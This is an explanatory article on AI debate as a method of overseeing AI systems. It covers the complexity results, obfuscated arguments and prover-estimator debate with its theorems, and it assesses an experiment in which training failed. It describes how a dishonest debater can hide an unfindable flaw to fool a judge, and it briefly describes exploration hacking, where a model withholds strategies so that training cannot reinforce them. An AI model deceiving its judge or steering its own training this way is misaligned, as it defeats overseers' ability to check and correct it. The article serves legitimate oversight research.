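# Making AI debate learnable through added supervision, structure and constraints

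## How debate is meant to work, and what training must add

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a claim before a weaker judge, either a human or a model standing in for one, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Training from human feedback breaks down when a task is too complicated for a person to judge, and they hoped that each debater, rewarded for winning, would point out mistakes in the other's argument that the judge would otherwise miss.

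Most of the theory since then concerns which rules make honesty the winning strategy if both sides play as well as they can. But AI systems have to learn to play well through trial, error and reward, and a proof that good play is honest does not show that training will produce good play.

### One code change, one small fact

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. Suppose an AI system has written a large one. An expert could read all of it carefully, but couldn't do this for every example in a training run. So the system that wrote the code, the prover, has to defend it, while a second system attacks it as a code reviewer would.

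The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The prover traces the function on that input step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the prover described. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version. The judge can then look up which version is installed and decide the debate for whoever is right about that, without needing to read the pull request.

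A fact about one library can decide a debate about a large code change because the reviewer was free to attack anywhere, and a strong reviewer attacks where the code is weakest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An opening move is good because of an enormous tree of possible continuations, which no novice could survey. But a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players, and that score is evidence about the whole tree. The inference depends on the players' strength. If the reviewer misses the broken line of code and attacks a sound one, the prover wins the debate and is rewarded for broken code.

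Under the general rules of the 2018 proposal, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making statements up to a limit, then the judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the answers alone and skip the debate. Irving and colleagues base the method's usefulness on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

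Later work makes the zooming-in explicit. The prover gives a decomposition of its claim, which is a set of q subclaims whose answers together determine the claim's answer. The simplest kind is a conjunction, where the main claim is true if every subclaim is. In the basic version, the opponent chooses one subclaim to dispute, and the prover decomposes that one. After d rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. The full tree has q<sup>d</sup> endpoints, and a debate reaches one of them.

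A good set of debate rules, or protocol, needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct answer can win, and soundness means that an opponent with comparable resources can beat a prover with a wrong answer. The difficulty is achieving both, since either is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a judge who rejects every answer is perfectly sound.

### What optimal play can decide

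The best-known theoretical result about debate comes from the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, which replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The paper asked which problems such a judge could decide by watching two perfect debaters. On its own, the judge can decide only the problems it can solve directly. If one AI system may give it a proposed solution to check, it can decide the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Each further turn of debate lets it decide more problems. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal debate lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

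One example is counting the prime numbers below a very large x. The prover states the count up to x and the count up to x/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the two halves must be false too. The opponent names a false half, the prover splits that half again, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge thereby checks a count over exponentially many numbers with some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

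The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the counting game depends on that assumption. In every round, the opponent has to know the true counts to tell which half is false, and the best known algorithm for computing them takes exponential time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a serious obstacle for any real debater, since finding the flawed subproblem may be far harder than producing the subproblems. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

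### Three ways for honesty to win

"Honesty is the winning strategy" can mean several things, and the differences matter for training. In a toy debate, the prover makes a two-part argument and can either argue honestly or hide a false step in one part. The opponent can check part 1, part 2 or both. The table gives the prover's payoff, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss; the opponent receives the reverse.

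| Prover's strategy | Opponent checks part 1 | Opponent checks part 2 | Opponent checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False step in part 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False step in part 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other player does. Honesty is dominant for the prover here, because no entry in the lower rows beats the entry for honesty in the same column. Checking both parts is dominant for the opponent. If the opponent can make only one check, the last column disappears and the opponent has no dominant strategy, because the right check depends on where the false step is.

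A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An honest prover and an opponent who checks part 1 are in equilibrium, because the prover already has the highest payoff in the table and the opponent loses whichever part it checks. If the prover instead puts a false step in part 2, the pair is not an equilibrium, because the opponent would gain by switching to part 2. The hope in the 2018 paper is that in all Nash equilibria of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

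In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, expecting the other to reply as well as it can. If the prover has to commit first, the opponent will answer any false step with the check that exposes it, so the prover does best by committing to be honest. This holds even when the opponent can make only one check.

All three notions lead to an honest prover in the toy game, but they differ greatly in what the opponent must learn. An opponent with a dominant strategy needs to learn only that strategy. When soundness holds only in the Stackelberg sense, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the replies may all differ, so an opponent in training has to keep finding the right one as the prover changes. The prover-estimator protocol, in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims, has a Stackelberg guarantee. Li and colleagues call this a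 technically much weaker condition than dominance, and add that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice. The claim about training is plausible because the opponent would not have to keep adapting to the prover, but their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs to support it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The most damaging known problem for debate arises because real debaters have limited computing power. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules as the dishonest side found ways around them. One tactic still worked after every change to the rules. *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. An argument is obfuscated if neither debater can feasibly find its flaw, even though both may know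 it has one.

The standard example of a debate failing also uses prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that x is composite. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on this. The prover nevertheless claims that x is prime.

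To defend the claim, the prover divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into q intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these q subclaims is false, because exactly one of the two primes lies in that range (or both lie at its end, if they are equal). The opponent knows that one subclaim is false but not which one. If it could reliably pick the right interval round after round, it could factor x. The overview *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the whole range up to x, where up to two intervals can contain a factor, but the difficulty is the same.

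So the opponent can only guess, and it picks the false interval with probability 1/q. The prover then splits the chosen interval into q smaller ones, and the opponent guesses again. It reaches the flaw after d rounds only if every guess was right, and the probability of that is 1/q<sup>d</sup>. With ten intervals and three rounds, that is 1 in 1,000. In the other 999 cases, the debate ends at an interval that contains no factor. The judge checks this correctly and awards the win to the prover.

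Repeating the debate does not help much. If each debate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching the prover, a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 debates, but there are only 1,000 small intervals to check. Barnes and Christiano point out that, in general, anyone able to check that many steps could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and look for flaws directly. Neither approach is feasible for numbers of cryptographic size. If x has 2,048 binary digits and the prover halves the range each time, reaching a single number takes roughly 1,024 rounds, and the chance of guessing right in every round is about 1 in 2<sup>1024</sup>.

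The judge can't simply believe an opponent who truthfully says that there is an error somewhere in an obfuscated argument, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound one. Suppose an honest prover argues that x is composite by giving a long proof that the primality test is reliable, and the opponent objects that some step is wrong but cannot say which. As in the debate over the obfuscated argument, the judge sees a long argument that the prover vouches for and the opponent vaguely doubts, and the step the judge ends up checking is almost certainly fine. Siding with the opponent in such cases sacrifices completeness, because honest provers with complicated arguments lose, while siding with the prover sacrifices soundness, because obfuscated arguments win.

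Barnes and Christiano did not think the cryptographic case would itself defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof, so that failing to find a flaw means little in the first case and a good deal in the second. They worried about how easily the same structure arose in ordinary language. For all the physics questions they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct obfuscated arguments that a judge could not tell from honest ones. To defend an answer this way, a debater finds a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and that sounds like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater asserts it, builds on it, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false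 assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments did not look reassuringly different. Barnes and Christiano give two partly expanded honest argument trees, each with around thirty nodes even though less than half of the tree is drawn. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide the endpoints in the honest side's favour, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. These worked examples don't measure how often obfuscation succeeds, but they show that the problem can arise without secret primes. They concluded that debate can confirm an argument only if random challenges would have found its flaws. For that, the argument must be either small or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

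### Four claims that need separate support

When someone says that debate makes AI systems honest, the statement usually bundles four claims:

1. Honesty wins at equilibrium.
2. The honest strategy is feasible to compute.
3. Training finds that strategy.
4. The trained behaviour holds on new questions.

The PSPACE theorem supports the first claim but takes the second for granted. Obfuscated arguments show that the first can be true while the second is false. Naming the interval that contains the factor is a winning reply to the false primality claim, but no practical debater can work out which interval that is.

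Honest debate may still be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* presents doubly-efficient debate, in which the prover writes out every step of its computation, the opponent points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a far more powerful liar. However, the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, and an AI system may have learned shortcuts whose human-readable version is too long for anyone to produce. Recursive decomposition would avoid writing out the whole argument, but it allows obfuscated arguments.

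Whether training finds honest play is a separate question. In Section 5.5 of their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues discuss near-optimal play, since no practical system plays optimally. They call whether such play is honest "a distinct question" from whether practical optimisation algorithms can find it. In the next section, they say they know of no theory that explains why self-play, which trains a system against copies of itself, should settle stably at optimal play. They describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and point out flaws, but with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

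The toy table shows how such a cycle could arise. Against an honest prover, every check earns the opponent the same payoff of 0, so the opponent's reward no longer favours careful checking. Once the opponent has drifted into checking only part 1, an honest argument and an argument with a false step in part 2 both earn the prover 1, so the prover's reward no longer favours honesty either. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for the prover, but it is not strictly better against this opponent, and the prover's training rewards come from playing this opponent.

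In the 2018 paper's experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. But the researchers decided beforehand which debater would be honest, and the debaters did not learn to play. They chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The result is some evidence, from a small problem, that honesty has the advantage when play is strong, but it is no evidence that training produces strong or honest play.

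*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate theory has largely continued to ignore whether debaters can learn a winning strategy. Earlier work analysed the game as if both debaters knew the judge's rule for reaching verdicts, but debaters in training have to infer it from the verdicts they receive. The paper points out that even if a winning strategy exists for the correct answer, debaters may not be able to find it.

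A model could also deliberately interfere with its own training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Its claims include "training has reached an approximate equilibrium" and "the system makes few mistakes at such an equilibrium", which a developer must defend separately. Training could fail to reach equilibrium because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a counterargument that it would rather humans did not know about. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to look for exploration hacking, but say they do not yet know how to rule it out.

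The claim about new questions matters because developers may run the trained system without an opponent, as the 2018 proposal allows, and then no one is there to catch a bad answer to an unfamiliar question. Guarantees that hold on average over the training questions do not cover questions of another kind. Buhl and colleagues therefore make a separate claim that the error rate does not drift upwards during deployment, and propose to support it by continuing debate training throughout. They also limit the argument to settings where a few wrong answers can do little damage, because even with continued training, some time passes between a system's first mistakes and their correction.

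## Prover-estimator debate and what its proof leaves to training

Ordinary recursive debate fails against obfuscated arguments because the opponent has to name a false subclaim that it cannot find. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to find a probability that is wrong, which is hard if it has hidden a flaw so well that it cannot find the flaw itself.

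Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). The main theorem in the first version of the full paper contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in their July 2026 revision by changing the definition of stability.

### The rounds of a debate

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pull request is correct. The estimator then gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer. On average, this reward is proportional to the probability the estimator gave the prover's answer.

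Each round after that has the same steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims. Both sides know the rule for combining the answers, such as "all must be true" or a majority vote.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and random draws turn these into a yes or no for each one.
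4. The rule combines the drawn answers into a yes (1) or no (0) for the current claim, which sets the round's payoff.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim.

The prover's payoff in step 4 is

stake × direction × (combined answer − earlier probability),

where the direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator receives the negative of this. Averaged over the random draws, the combined answer equals the probability that the new estimates imply for the claim. The round therefore tests whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose it gave the pull request a 0.5 chance of being correct, and its estimates for the subclaims now imply 0.9. A prover that said "too low" earns 0.4 times the stake, and one that said "too high" loses the same amount.

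In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the combined answer, so the estimator's probability is compared with a human judgement. A fresh run of the prover that has not seen the debate provides the evidence for this verdict. Otherwise the prover could tailor its evidence to the line of attack and contradict itself from one endpoint to another.

The stakes rise as the debate goes on. Each stake is ρ times the one before, and the last is 1. Here ρ measures how far errors in the subclaims can spread to the main claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds of decomposition, the stakes are as follows.

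| Stage | What the estimator's latest probability meets | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The prover's answer | 1/256 |
| First decomposition | The estimates for the first set of subclaims | 1/64 |
| Second decomposition | The estimates for the second set | 1/16 |
| Third decomposition | The estimates for the third set | 1/4 |
| End | The judge's verdict | 1 |

### Why the stakes rise, and what the 2026 revision corrected

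The rising stakes protect an honest prover from an estimator that lies. Suppose the pull request is correct and the prover says so, but the estimator gives this claim a probability of only 0.5. The prover replies that this is too low and presents its subclaims, all of which are true.

If the estimator now gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply a probability of 1 for the main claim, and the prover receives 0.5 × 1/64. To avoid this, the estimator can distort its subclaim estimates so that they again imply 0.5. Stability sets a minimum size for that distortion. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρe. With ρ = 4, an error of 0.5 in the main claim's probability requires an error of at least 0.125 in some subclaim's probability, and the prover picks that subclaim.

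The estimator can do the same in the next two rounds, shrinking its error to about 0.031 and then to about 0.0078. It then loses 0.0078 × 1 on the judge's verdict, the same as 0.5 × 1/64. Since the error shrinks by a factor of at most 4 per round while the stake grows by a factor of 4, the estimator gains nothing by delaying its loss. Including the opening reward, the prover earns about 0.0098 in this debate. A truthful estimator would have limited the prover to 1/256, or about 0.0039, so the estimator does best by telling the truth.

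The corrected error was in the definition of stability. The first version limited changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers already drawn. The 2026 definition limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its chance of being true when nothing is known about the other answers. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who helped write the revision, found and fixed the mistake.

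A majority vote over three true subclaims shows why this matters. Suppose the estimator gives a 5% chance to each of the three cases where exactly two subclaims are false, and 85% to all three being true. Each subclaim then has a 10% marginal probability of being false, but the vote fails 15% of the time. The conditional probabilities move much further, since the second subclaim has a 50% chance of being false if the first is false.

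A definition that only considers estimates whose conditional probabilities all stay within 10 percentage points of the truth excludes this case. The vote fails at most 2.8% of the time under the estimates it includes, so the definition makes the argument look more robust than it is against an estimator that treats the subclaims as either all true or all false. The corrected ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity of the combining rule, a quantity from the theory of query complexity.

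### Why hiding the flaw stops paying

We return to the false claim that x is prime, with the possible factors divided into ten intervals, one of which contains a factor. For simplicity, we assume that neither debater can do better than guess which interval it is, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

An estimator can run a primality test, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0, and the prover gets no opening reward. For the ten subclaims, the estimator estimates that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the subclaims cannot all be true, which agrees with its earlier probability of 0, so the prover gets no reward from the consistency test either.

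The prover now picks an interval. The estimator has given a probability of 0.9 that this interval contains no factor. Suppose the judge can check it directly. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero. If it says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero. The prover knows that a flaw exists, but the estimator's probabilities already reflect that knowledge. To gain on average, the prover would need to know something about the flaw's location that the estimator does not.

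The estimator must estimate how the subclaims depend on each other as well as how likely each one is. If it gave each interval an independent 0.9 chance of containing no factor, the chance that all ten contain none would be about 0.35. That contradicts its earlier estimate of 0, and a prover that had chosen "too low" would be rewarded for the difference. To avoid such contradictions in general, the estimator needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the 2<sup>q</sup> possible combinations of answers.

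Real obfuscated arguments will rarely leave both sides equally ignorant about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle the general case with computational indistinguishability. Let h(x) be the estimator's joint distribution for question x and its subclaims, and let z be a set of answers. A test f looks at the question, the answers and the estimator's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth, up to a margin δ, if every test in some family satisfies

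| average of f(x, z, h(x)) with true answers z − average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x) | < δ.

The averages are over both questions and draws. The family contains every test the prover could run with a few calls to its own strategy and some extra arithmetic.

The prover's payoffs belong to this family, and the soundness proof depends on that. The payoff in a round is a function of the estimator's probabilities, the drawn answers and the prover's choices. Replacing the drawn answers with the true ones would change the prover's average payoff by at most about δ. With the true answers, the payoff depends only on whether the prover correctly identified the direction of the estimator's earlier error. A positive average payoff from doing so would also distinguish the estimates from the truth, so it too can be at most about δ. Apart from these small amounts, the prover receives only the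 opening reward, which is on average proportional to how often its answers are correct.

The same move by the estimator can defeat an honest argument that depends on every one of its parts. If all ten intervals were free of factors, an estimator could still claim that exactly one of them contained a factor. The prover could then point only to errors of 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. With the stakes in the table, it would earn 0.001, whereas a stable argument would earn at least 0.0039. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it treats both as failures, and honest provers have to find stable arguments if any exist.

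### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 of the revised paper gives a guarantee for each side. The completeness guarantee applies when some available prover can correctly answer every subclaim in a decomposition and the decomposition is ρ-stable. An honest prover can then earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any estimator, however large. The average is only over the random draws within the debate, so the guarantee holds for each question that meets both conditions.

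The soundness half needs neither condition. For any prover, including one that makes unstable arguments from subclaims that nobody can answer, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff below

P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where P is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes. This estimator is a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations, of size O(q·2<sup>3q</sup>·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question. Each operation may consult the prover's own strategy. This is the sense in which the estimator needs only comparable means. Its size depends on how many calls it makes to the prover's abilities, and it never has to solve the prover's hard subclaims.

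With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover that is always right earns at least 1/256, while a prover that is right half the time earns less than 1/512 + η.

Theorem 6.2 turns this gap into a statement about approximate Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits first and each side may fall short of its best payoff by up to α. If the prover can usually find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, and α is below ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, then the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium.

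Suppose again that ρ = 4 and d = 3, and that the prover answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly. A near-best reply by the estimator holds the prover's payoff to at most (1 − γ)/256 + η + α. An honest strategy would have earned the prover at least (1 − 2ε)/256, where the 2ε allows for questions with no available honest argument. Since the prover is within α of its best payoff, this honest payoff can exceed the upper bound by at most α. Rearranging gives γ ≤ 2ε + 256η + 512α. Setting η to ε/256 and keeping α below ε/256 makes the total less than 5ε.

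### An estimator that exists but cannot be built this way

Soundness depends on a good estimator, and the proof shows only that one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this by describing a procedure that would construct it. The procedure fixes the prover and starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. It then searches for a test that separates the estimator's probabilities from the truth by at least δ. If it finds one, it uses that test to adjust the estimates and searches again.

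This is online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting repeatedly when each new loss may be chosen adversarially. Its regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of a fixed alternative, here the truth. After T adjustments, the regret is at most a constant divided by √T. But as long as some test succeeds at every step, the regret is at least δ. Tests can therefore keep succeeding for at most a constant times 1/δ² adjustments.

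The finished estimator repeats the recorded adjustments on each new question, consulting the prover's strategy at each adjustment. It can be fairly small because it does not need the true answers to do this. Choosing the adjustments does require them, because the only way to know whether a test separates the estimates from the truth is to compare the two, and in general finding the truth takes an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their gradient descent algorithm "cannot be run". A developer who had many true answers to such questions could train on them directly and would have much less use for debate.

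An estimator in training has weaker information. It receives the judge's verdicts on small claims at the endpoints, along with rewards and penalties that depend on whether its own estimates agree with each other. The hope is that the verdicts correct the estimates one level up, which then correct those above them, up to the main question. This might work, since reinforcement learning often passes information backwards from final outcomes to earlier decisions. But Theorem 6.1 only bounds the size of the finished estimator. It doesn't show whether an ordinary training method would find that estimator, or how many debates it would need.

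The theorem also assumes a fixed prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The estimator therefore has to be the follower in the equilibrium. Their definition of equilibrium also requires the estimator to have a near-best reply to every strategy the prover might have chosen, but a training run produces one estimator, adapted to the provers it has trained against. They recommend training the estimator more often than the prover, so that the prover's updates come from debates against a well-adapted opponent.

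Completeness makes the problem easier because it holds against every estimator. In the running example, a prover that switched completely to honest, stable arguments would earn at least 1/256, even against an estimator that had adapted to its earlier lies. But training usually changes behaviour a little at a time, and the theorem does not guarantee that a partly honest prover earns more than a dishonest one.

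Training with a weak estimator could also reward the wrong skill. A correct answer directly earns the prover at most the opening stake of 1/256. Suppose the estimator gives a false subclaim a probability of 0.9, the prover says "too high", and the judge checks the subclaim. The prover then earns 0.9, about 230 times as much, whether or not its original answer was right. Good estimates make such opportunities rare, so the opening reward can then determine which strategy is best. Until the estimates are good, training may mostly teach the prover to find questions that the estimator gets badly wrong.

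Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, because the payoff must fall below a known threshold if the prover has no suitable honest arguments. This inference requires the estimator to play close to its best reply. If the estimator is poor, a high payoff could mean either that the prover is honest or that it has learned to exploit the estimator, so the developer would need separate evidence of the estimator's quality.

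### How precise training would have to be

The theorems require a very small equilibrium error α even for small debates. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, while the final verdict alone can change the payoff by almost 1. This guarantees only that the prover is right more than 75% of the time, since 5ε is 0.25. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be 0.002 and α would have to be below about 0.000008.

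The honest prover's 1/256 is also small compared with the noise in a single debate. Suppose a debate ends on a subclaim to which the estimator correctly assigns a probability of 0.9. A prover that says "too low" then receives either 0.1 or −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It takes roughly 24,000 such debates for an average difference of 1/256 to equal two standard errors. Developers can run that many debates between models, but each one needs a verdict on its final claim. If they use a model as judge to save human effort, its mistakes would have to be rare or unsystematic enough not to hide a difference of 1/256.

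The signal weakens as debates get deeper. With ρ still at 4 and six rounds of decomposition, the honest payoff falls to 1/16,384. Ordinary recursive debate still does worse when the opponent has to guess, because with ten subclaims per round, a random challenge at that depth reaches a single hidden flaw only once in a million debates. The advantage comes from ρ being well below q, so the protocol helps most when arguments have many parts and depend only weakly on each.

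The bound on the estimator's size is also worst for those arguments. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is 4,096 when each claim has four subclaims and about a billion when it has ten, because the estimator has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. Li and colleagues describe a vote over 99 pieces of evidence, two-thirds of them in favour, for which ρ is only 4, but with 99 subclaims 2<sup>3q</sup> is about 10<sup>89</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant that does not grow with the length of the question.

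The small margin η also makes the bound larger. In the running example, η must be about 0.0002, so the 1/η² in the bound is about 26 million. Multiplying out the expression inside the O(·) gives roughly 4 trillion times n for four subclaims and 2.5 quintillion times n for ten. Because O(·) hides a constant factor, these products show how the bound grows and are not estimates for a real system.

The bound could also be far too pessimistic, because it applies to the estimator that one proof constructs. A language model, which doesn't store a separate number for each of a billion combinations, may learn a compact way to express which subclaims tend to fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether every good estimator has to be large. In practice, they suggest getting the estimates from repeated samples of a model's output or from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its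 answer. They don't prove that either method would give estimates indistinguishable from the truth.

### Right on average

Soundness and the equilibrium guarantee hold only on average over the questions used in training. If the prover is right on more than 75% of them, the theorem allows all of its errors to fall on one subject that makes up a fifth of the questions. Indistinguishability has the same limit, because an estimator can be badly wrong about a rare kind of question without changing the average by more than δ. In a single debate, the payoff is only imperfectly correlated with whether the prover was right, so a user with one important question learns less from that debate than the theorem might suggest.

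A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for training. Li and colleagues point out that training already maximises expected reward, so an average guarantee is the right kind to show that provers at equilibrium will be honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think their approach cannot avoid averages, but they leave proving this formally as an open problem. Neither theorem extends to questions unlike those in training, because the estimator may no longer be indistinguishable from the truth on them.

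The theory predicts that provers trained against good estimators should become more honest. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report what they describe as the first end-to-end trial of the protocol with reinforcement learning.

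## An experiment in which the protocol's incentives did not produce honest debaters

Guan and Hou trained small language models as prover and estimator, and neither improved reliably. The estimator's probabilities stayed poor, and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou take this as a sign of a general gap between what a protocol rewards and what models learn from those rewards. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a gap because it left out central parts of the protocol and barely trained the prover. It is still useful because it shows how much has to work before models can learn anything from the protocol's rewards.

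### What they trained

The debates were about questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim down step by step while the estimator gave probabilities. A much stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

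In the main runs, both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

The estimator trained by supervised learning after every batch of debates. Its loss was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave a subclaim and y is 1 if the judge considered the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if y is 1 and 0.81 if y is 0, while a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 either way.

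Guan and Hou trained the prover with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They added a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the prover's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They say the rewards encouraged the prover to pick subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct final answers, but they give no reward formula.

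They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, following the leader-follower structure of the theory. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most 20 updates. They ran three debates on each claim in a batch. If GRPO compared only those three, a claim provided no training signal for the prover when all three debates earned the same reward.

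Guan and Hou describe two trained baselines but report no results for either. One is a single model that answers directly, and the other is a conventional debate in which the opponent picks the subclaim to attack. They compare the trained debaters only with untrained models debating 300 held-out questions, and they don't report the trained debaters' final-answer accuracy. The paper therefore doesn't show whether training made the answers more or less accurate.

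### What the training curves show

The untrained estimator's Brier score varied widely across sets of debates. A few scores of zero came from cases where the estimator failed to give a valid probability, not from perfect predictions.

With training, the 1B estimator avoided some of the worst scores early on but did not improve steadily. Its accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6. This could be no better than calling every subclaim true, which would be equally accurate if 60% of the subclaims were true. Guan and Hou do not report that percentage.

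A noisy Brier score is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Suppose an estimator can be right at most 60% of the time, and it correctly reports a probability of 0.6. Its average score is 0.24, only 0.01 better than it would get by always reporting 0.5. If three debates produce ten subclaims, the average score over those subclaims has a standard error of about 0.03, three times the improvement. A perfectly calibrated estimator with so little information would therefore also produce a jagged curve.

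The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence stayed almost perfectly flat, which means the updates had hardly changed the prover. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In the runs with the two larger models, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

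In one published debate from the trained 3B model, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second, where the debate ended, was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave a probability near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt included the passage.

This kind of drift makes a debate useless. Suppose the main claim is that a ship's captain lied to protect his crew. The prover offers the subclaim that the captain spoke to the crew on the second night, and then that the ship had two decks. The judge can correctly check the number of decks, but the verdict has no bearing on whether the captain lied.

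### Degenerate strategies and missing plots

The abstract makes stronger claims than the paper's results support. According to the abstract, the debaters "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria".

The results show no sign that the prover learned to exploit the estimator. If it had, its reward would have risen during training and it would have moved away from the original model, but neither happened. Guan and Hou also say in their discussion that the reward did not push the prover towards exploiting the estimator's errors.

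The printed debate and the estimator's probabilities near 0.5 do show uninformative play, but the models may have played this way from the start. Showing that they had settled at an equilibrium would require holding one model fixed, training the other further and finding that it could not earn more reward. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar test to detect exploration hacking, in which the estimator trains further against a fixed prover. Guan and Hou report no such test.

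The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations using PCA and t-SNE, two methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and t-SNE arranges points so that close neighbours stay close. The paper includes no such plots, and all six figures show training or evaluation curves. Such plots could show whether a model's internal states differ between true and false subclaims, or whether training had changed them. Even clear plots would not have established why training failed, because they could not show that the model uses the difference when it answers or that the rewards produced it.

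### The diagnosis and the proposed remedies

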